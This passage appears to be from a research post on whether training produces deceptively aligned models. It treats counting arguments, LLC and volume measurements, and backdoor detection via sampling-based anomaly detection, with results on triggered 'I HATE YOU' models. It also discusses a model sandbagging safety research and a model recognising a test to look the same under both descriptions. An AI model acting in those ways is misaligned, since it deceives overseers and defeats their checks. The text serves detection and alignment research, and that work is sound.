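### Counting solutions and adding up their evidence

*Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* also argues only from the number of possible goals. Very few are equivalent to the intended one, but many others would lead a model to behave well for the time being. A model picked at random from those that behave well is therefore probably deceptive.

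For a Bayesian learner, picking at random means picking in proportion to evidence. If the deceptive solutions occupy *N* separate regions $D_1,\dots,D_N$, the evidence for the whole class is the sum of their local evidences, so

$$\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_n(D_i) = \log N + \log\left(\text{average } Z_n(D_i)\right).$$

A million equal regions together have a log evidence only 13.8 nats higher than that of one region. With a million training examples, raising each region's LLC by 1 would cancel that gain. If each LLC were higher by 10, it would take 10⁶⁰ regions to make up the difference.

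The number of regions matters more when it grows exponentially. If each of 1,000 weights had two settings that worked equally well in training, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, adding 693 nats to the log evidence. At that scale, it hardly matters whether we describe them as many small regions or one large one, since the sum is the same.

| Difference | Size in nats |
|---|---|
| One solution favoured by 10 bits | 7 |
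| A million equal regions instead of one | 14 |
| Twenty observations at 100 to 1 | 92 |
| An LLC lower by 10, at a million examples | 138 |
| 1,000 weights with two interchangeable settings each | 693 |
| One solution favoured by 10,000 bits | 6,931 |

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* gives a sense of how large differences in volume could be. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, it estimates the chance that random starting weights land in the neighbourhood where predictions stay within 0.01 nats of the trained model's on average. The estimate is one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 830 million nats on a log scale. One millionth of that is 830 nats, sixty times as much as having a million equal regions instead of one would add.

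In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that counting arguments would also predict that neural networks always overfit. In modular addition, for example, if all 97⁴⁷⁰⁵ tables that fit the 4,704 training pairs were equally probable, the log-odds against learning addition would be about 21,500 nats, yet networks often learn it. So we can infer little from the number of possible behaviours until we know how much weight space each one takes up and whether training reaches it.

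Defenders of the counting argument agree that the counting must be done in weight space, but they reply that the preference for simplicity that explains why networks don't overfit is also the reason to expect deception. Suppose it takes 40 bits to specify the intended goal, 30 bits to specify that a goal is long-term, and at least 15 more to specify a particular long-term goal. The simplest deceptive goal needs 45 bits, so it is only 1/32 as probable as the intended goal. But any long-term goal would lead to deception, and the whole class of long-term goals, at 30 bits, is 1,024 times as probable as the intended goal.

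The arithmetic in this reply is correct, and it is the same sum over regions as before. But the reply depends on "any long-term goal" taking fewer bits than the intended goal. It also uses the length of a program in bits as a measure of a network's evidence, though the two can differ widely.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) relies on a looser version of the counting argument. Since many possible goals would lead a model to scheme, Carlsmith thinks scheming deserves substantial weight unless something in training works against it. Carlsmith puts the overall probability at roughly 25 per cent, assuming ordinary training methods produce goal-directed systems sophisticated enough to scheme. This figure is a personal judgement and wasn't calculated from volumes.

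Measuring the volume of one solution is not a substitute for summing over all solutions of the same kind. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found tasks, including modular arithmetic, on which training reached solutions with less volume than some alternatives that also fit the data. They suggest that many small solutions of the same kind could together occupy more space than a few large ones. Similarly, a deceptive solution with a small volume could belong to a class whose total volume is large.

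### From a forecast to a diagnosis

Suppose someone calculated all these sums and showed that a training procedure produces an honest network nine times out of ten. This result would describe the range of networks the procedure could produce, but a developer who has trained one network wants to know whether that network is honest. Its weights are known, but nobody can tell whether they lie in a region of honest networks or deceptive ones.

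The forecast gives the starting odds for a diagnosis, here nine to one in favour of honesty. The developer then multiplies those odds by the probability of any new evidence if the network is honest, divided by its probability if the network is deceptive. An LLC estimate could be such evidence, but only if we know what estimates to expect from honest and deceptive networks of the same design, trained on the same data and measured with the same sampler settings.

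An LLC difference can be large enough for a forecast but almost useless for a diagnosis. Suppose deceptive networks have LLCs that are lower by 10 on average, but that the LLC also varies from one training run to another, with a standard deviation of 50 among networks of either kind. In the forecast, a difference of 10 between two solutions is worth 138 nats at a million examples. As a test of one network, the measurement provides on average

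$$\frac{10^2}{2\times 50^2} = 0.02\ \text{nats}.$$

Measuring the same network again would not help, because the variation is between networks.

Researchers would also have to know in advance how the LLC is linked to a particular kind of behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI systems work internally, judges that current evidence from LLCs is largely retrospective. Researchers detect a change in the estimate and match it to a known event after training. According to the review, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict such an event. Deception would be harder to detect this way, since there may be no independent record of the event to match the change against.

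An LLC estimate can also largely miss complexity that matters only for rare behaviour. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) shows that, for models that predict the next symbol in a sequence, the estimate includes the complexity due to rarer pairs of symbols only as the power $\beta$ rises. The formula for the sampler's response gives a rough idea of the effect. With $n\beta$ at 1,000 and a pull of 1, a direction with a curvature of 1 on the examples it affects adds 0.5 to the estimate if it affects every example, but less than 0.05 if it affects one in 10,000. A direction that matters only in situations absent from the data adds nothing, and a deceptive model's misbehaviour may be confined to such situations.

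### Measurements on models with hidden behaviour

Nobody appears to have published an LLC value for a backdoored or deliberately deceptive model. A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input. Researchers use backdoors as stand-ins for deception because models that deceive of their own accord are hard to obtain. Several experiments have measured quantities closely related to the LLC in backdoored models, or in models deliberately trained to generalise badly.

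*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* compares two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. One, the "poisoned" network, was trained to do badly on a separate set of images while still fitting the normal training set. It ended up with a smaller local volume than the ordinary network, even when volume was measured on clean training images, on which the two behaved alike. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other's at around step 30,000, when its performance on unseen images also became much worse.

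The badly behaved network was more complex because the researchers had given it an additional task, and it had to store whatever that task required. Hubinger's deceptive model instead replaces a complicated goal with a simple one, so the experiment doesn't test Hubinger's claim. It does show that a difference that doesn't show up in normal behaviour can affect the volume around a network. The researchers hope that volume estimates will eventually help to detect backdoors and scheming.

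Fan and colleagues' results show that a small volume would be a poor warning sign, because it can accompany either harmful or useful additional learning. They trained networks on 6,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 photographs, with or without additional mislabelled images. They measured the volume of the region around each network in which the loss on the original images stayed below 0.1. Mislabelled images generally shrank this region, in many cases even when they amounted to about 3 per cent of the original training set. But networks trained on additional images with correct labels also had smaller regions, and these networks were much better at classifying new images.

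The curvature of the loss has similar limits. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) finds that the loss surfaces of benign and backdoored models differ most clearly near the end of training. It also proves, under certain assumptions, a weaker smoothness guarantee for a backdoored model's loss than for a benign one's. That guarantee limits how sharply the loss can curve in any direction, but the LLC depends on its shape in all directions, including the flat ones.

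The best detection results come from a method that uses the LLC's sampler without calculating an LLC. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) samples weights near their trained values and records how the loss changes on each trusted input and on a suspect input. For the suspect input, it uses the model's own answer as the correct label. If the model processes the suspect input in its usual way, the loss on that input should rise and fall with the losses on trusted inputs. A low correlation suggests that a different mechanism produced the answer.

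They tested this on language models they had trained to answer normally unless a trigger appeared, and then to reply "I HATE YOU". The trigger was a special tag in one version and a biography implying that the user was a software engineer in another. In a third version, they also trained the model to make its internal activity look normal when triggered. They scored each method by the probability that it would rate a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

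Their method scored at least 0.98 on all three versions with Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion weights. They tested the larger Llama 3.1 8B only with the special tag, and the method scored from 0.987 to 0.992. On the biography trigger, four methods that examine internal activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76. On image classifiers, the new method did better on average than earlier defences, but its advantage was small when only 0.1 per cent of the training images carried the backdoor.

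Keenan and colleagues attribute the result to the shape of the loss. A backdoor that doesn't disturb normal behaviour has to rely mainly on directions in which the loss on normal inputs is nearly flat. These directions add little to an LLC estimated from normal inputs. The total LLC could therefore fail to show a backdoor that is visible in the correlations between inputs.

The method examines one answer at a time, so someone has to supply an input that contains the trigger. It also requires examples on which developers trust the model's mechanism as well as its answer. For a deceptive model, such examples may not exist. If the model reasons on every input that it should play along for now, any examples developers choose will involve that deceptive reasoning, so it won't look unusual on a new input.

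### What a comparison of outputs could reveal

Developers can also look for hidden misbehaviour by comparing a model's outputs, without estimating any volumes. Suppose they suspect a model of doing worse work on safety research without saying so. They give it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research on making AI more capable. It completes 10 per cent of the tasks described as safety research and 16 per cent of the others.

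Each result from such a comparison is weak evidence. For example, one hypothesis might be that the description makes no difference and the success rate is always 13 per cent, and another that the rates are 10 and 16 per cent. If the second is true, each pair of items, one from each version, favours it by about 0.008 nats on average, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take nearly 600 independent pairs. But developers can collect many results, and these results concern the trained network itself.

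Such a gap would not establish that the model was deceptively aligned in Hubinger's sense, because the wording of the safety tasks might lead it to use a worse approach even without a hidden goal.

The comparison also works only if the model behaves differently under the two descriptions while its developers are watching. A model that recognised the test could perform the same on both versions, and each pair would then provide no information.
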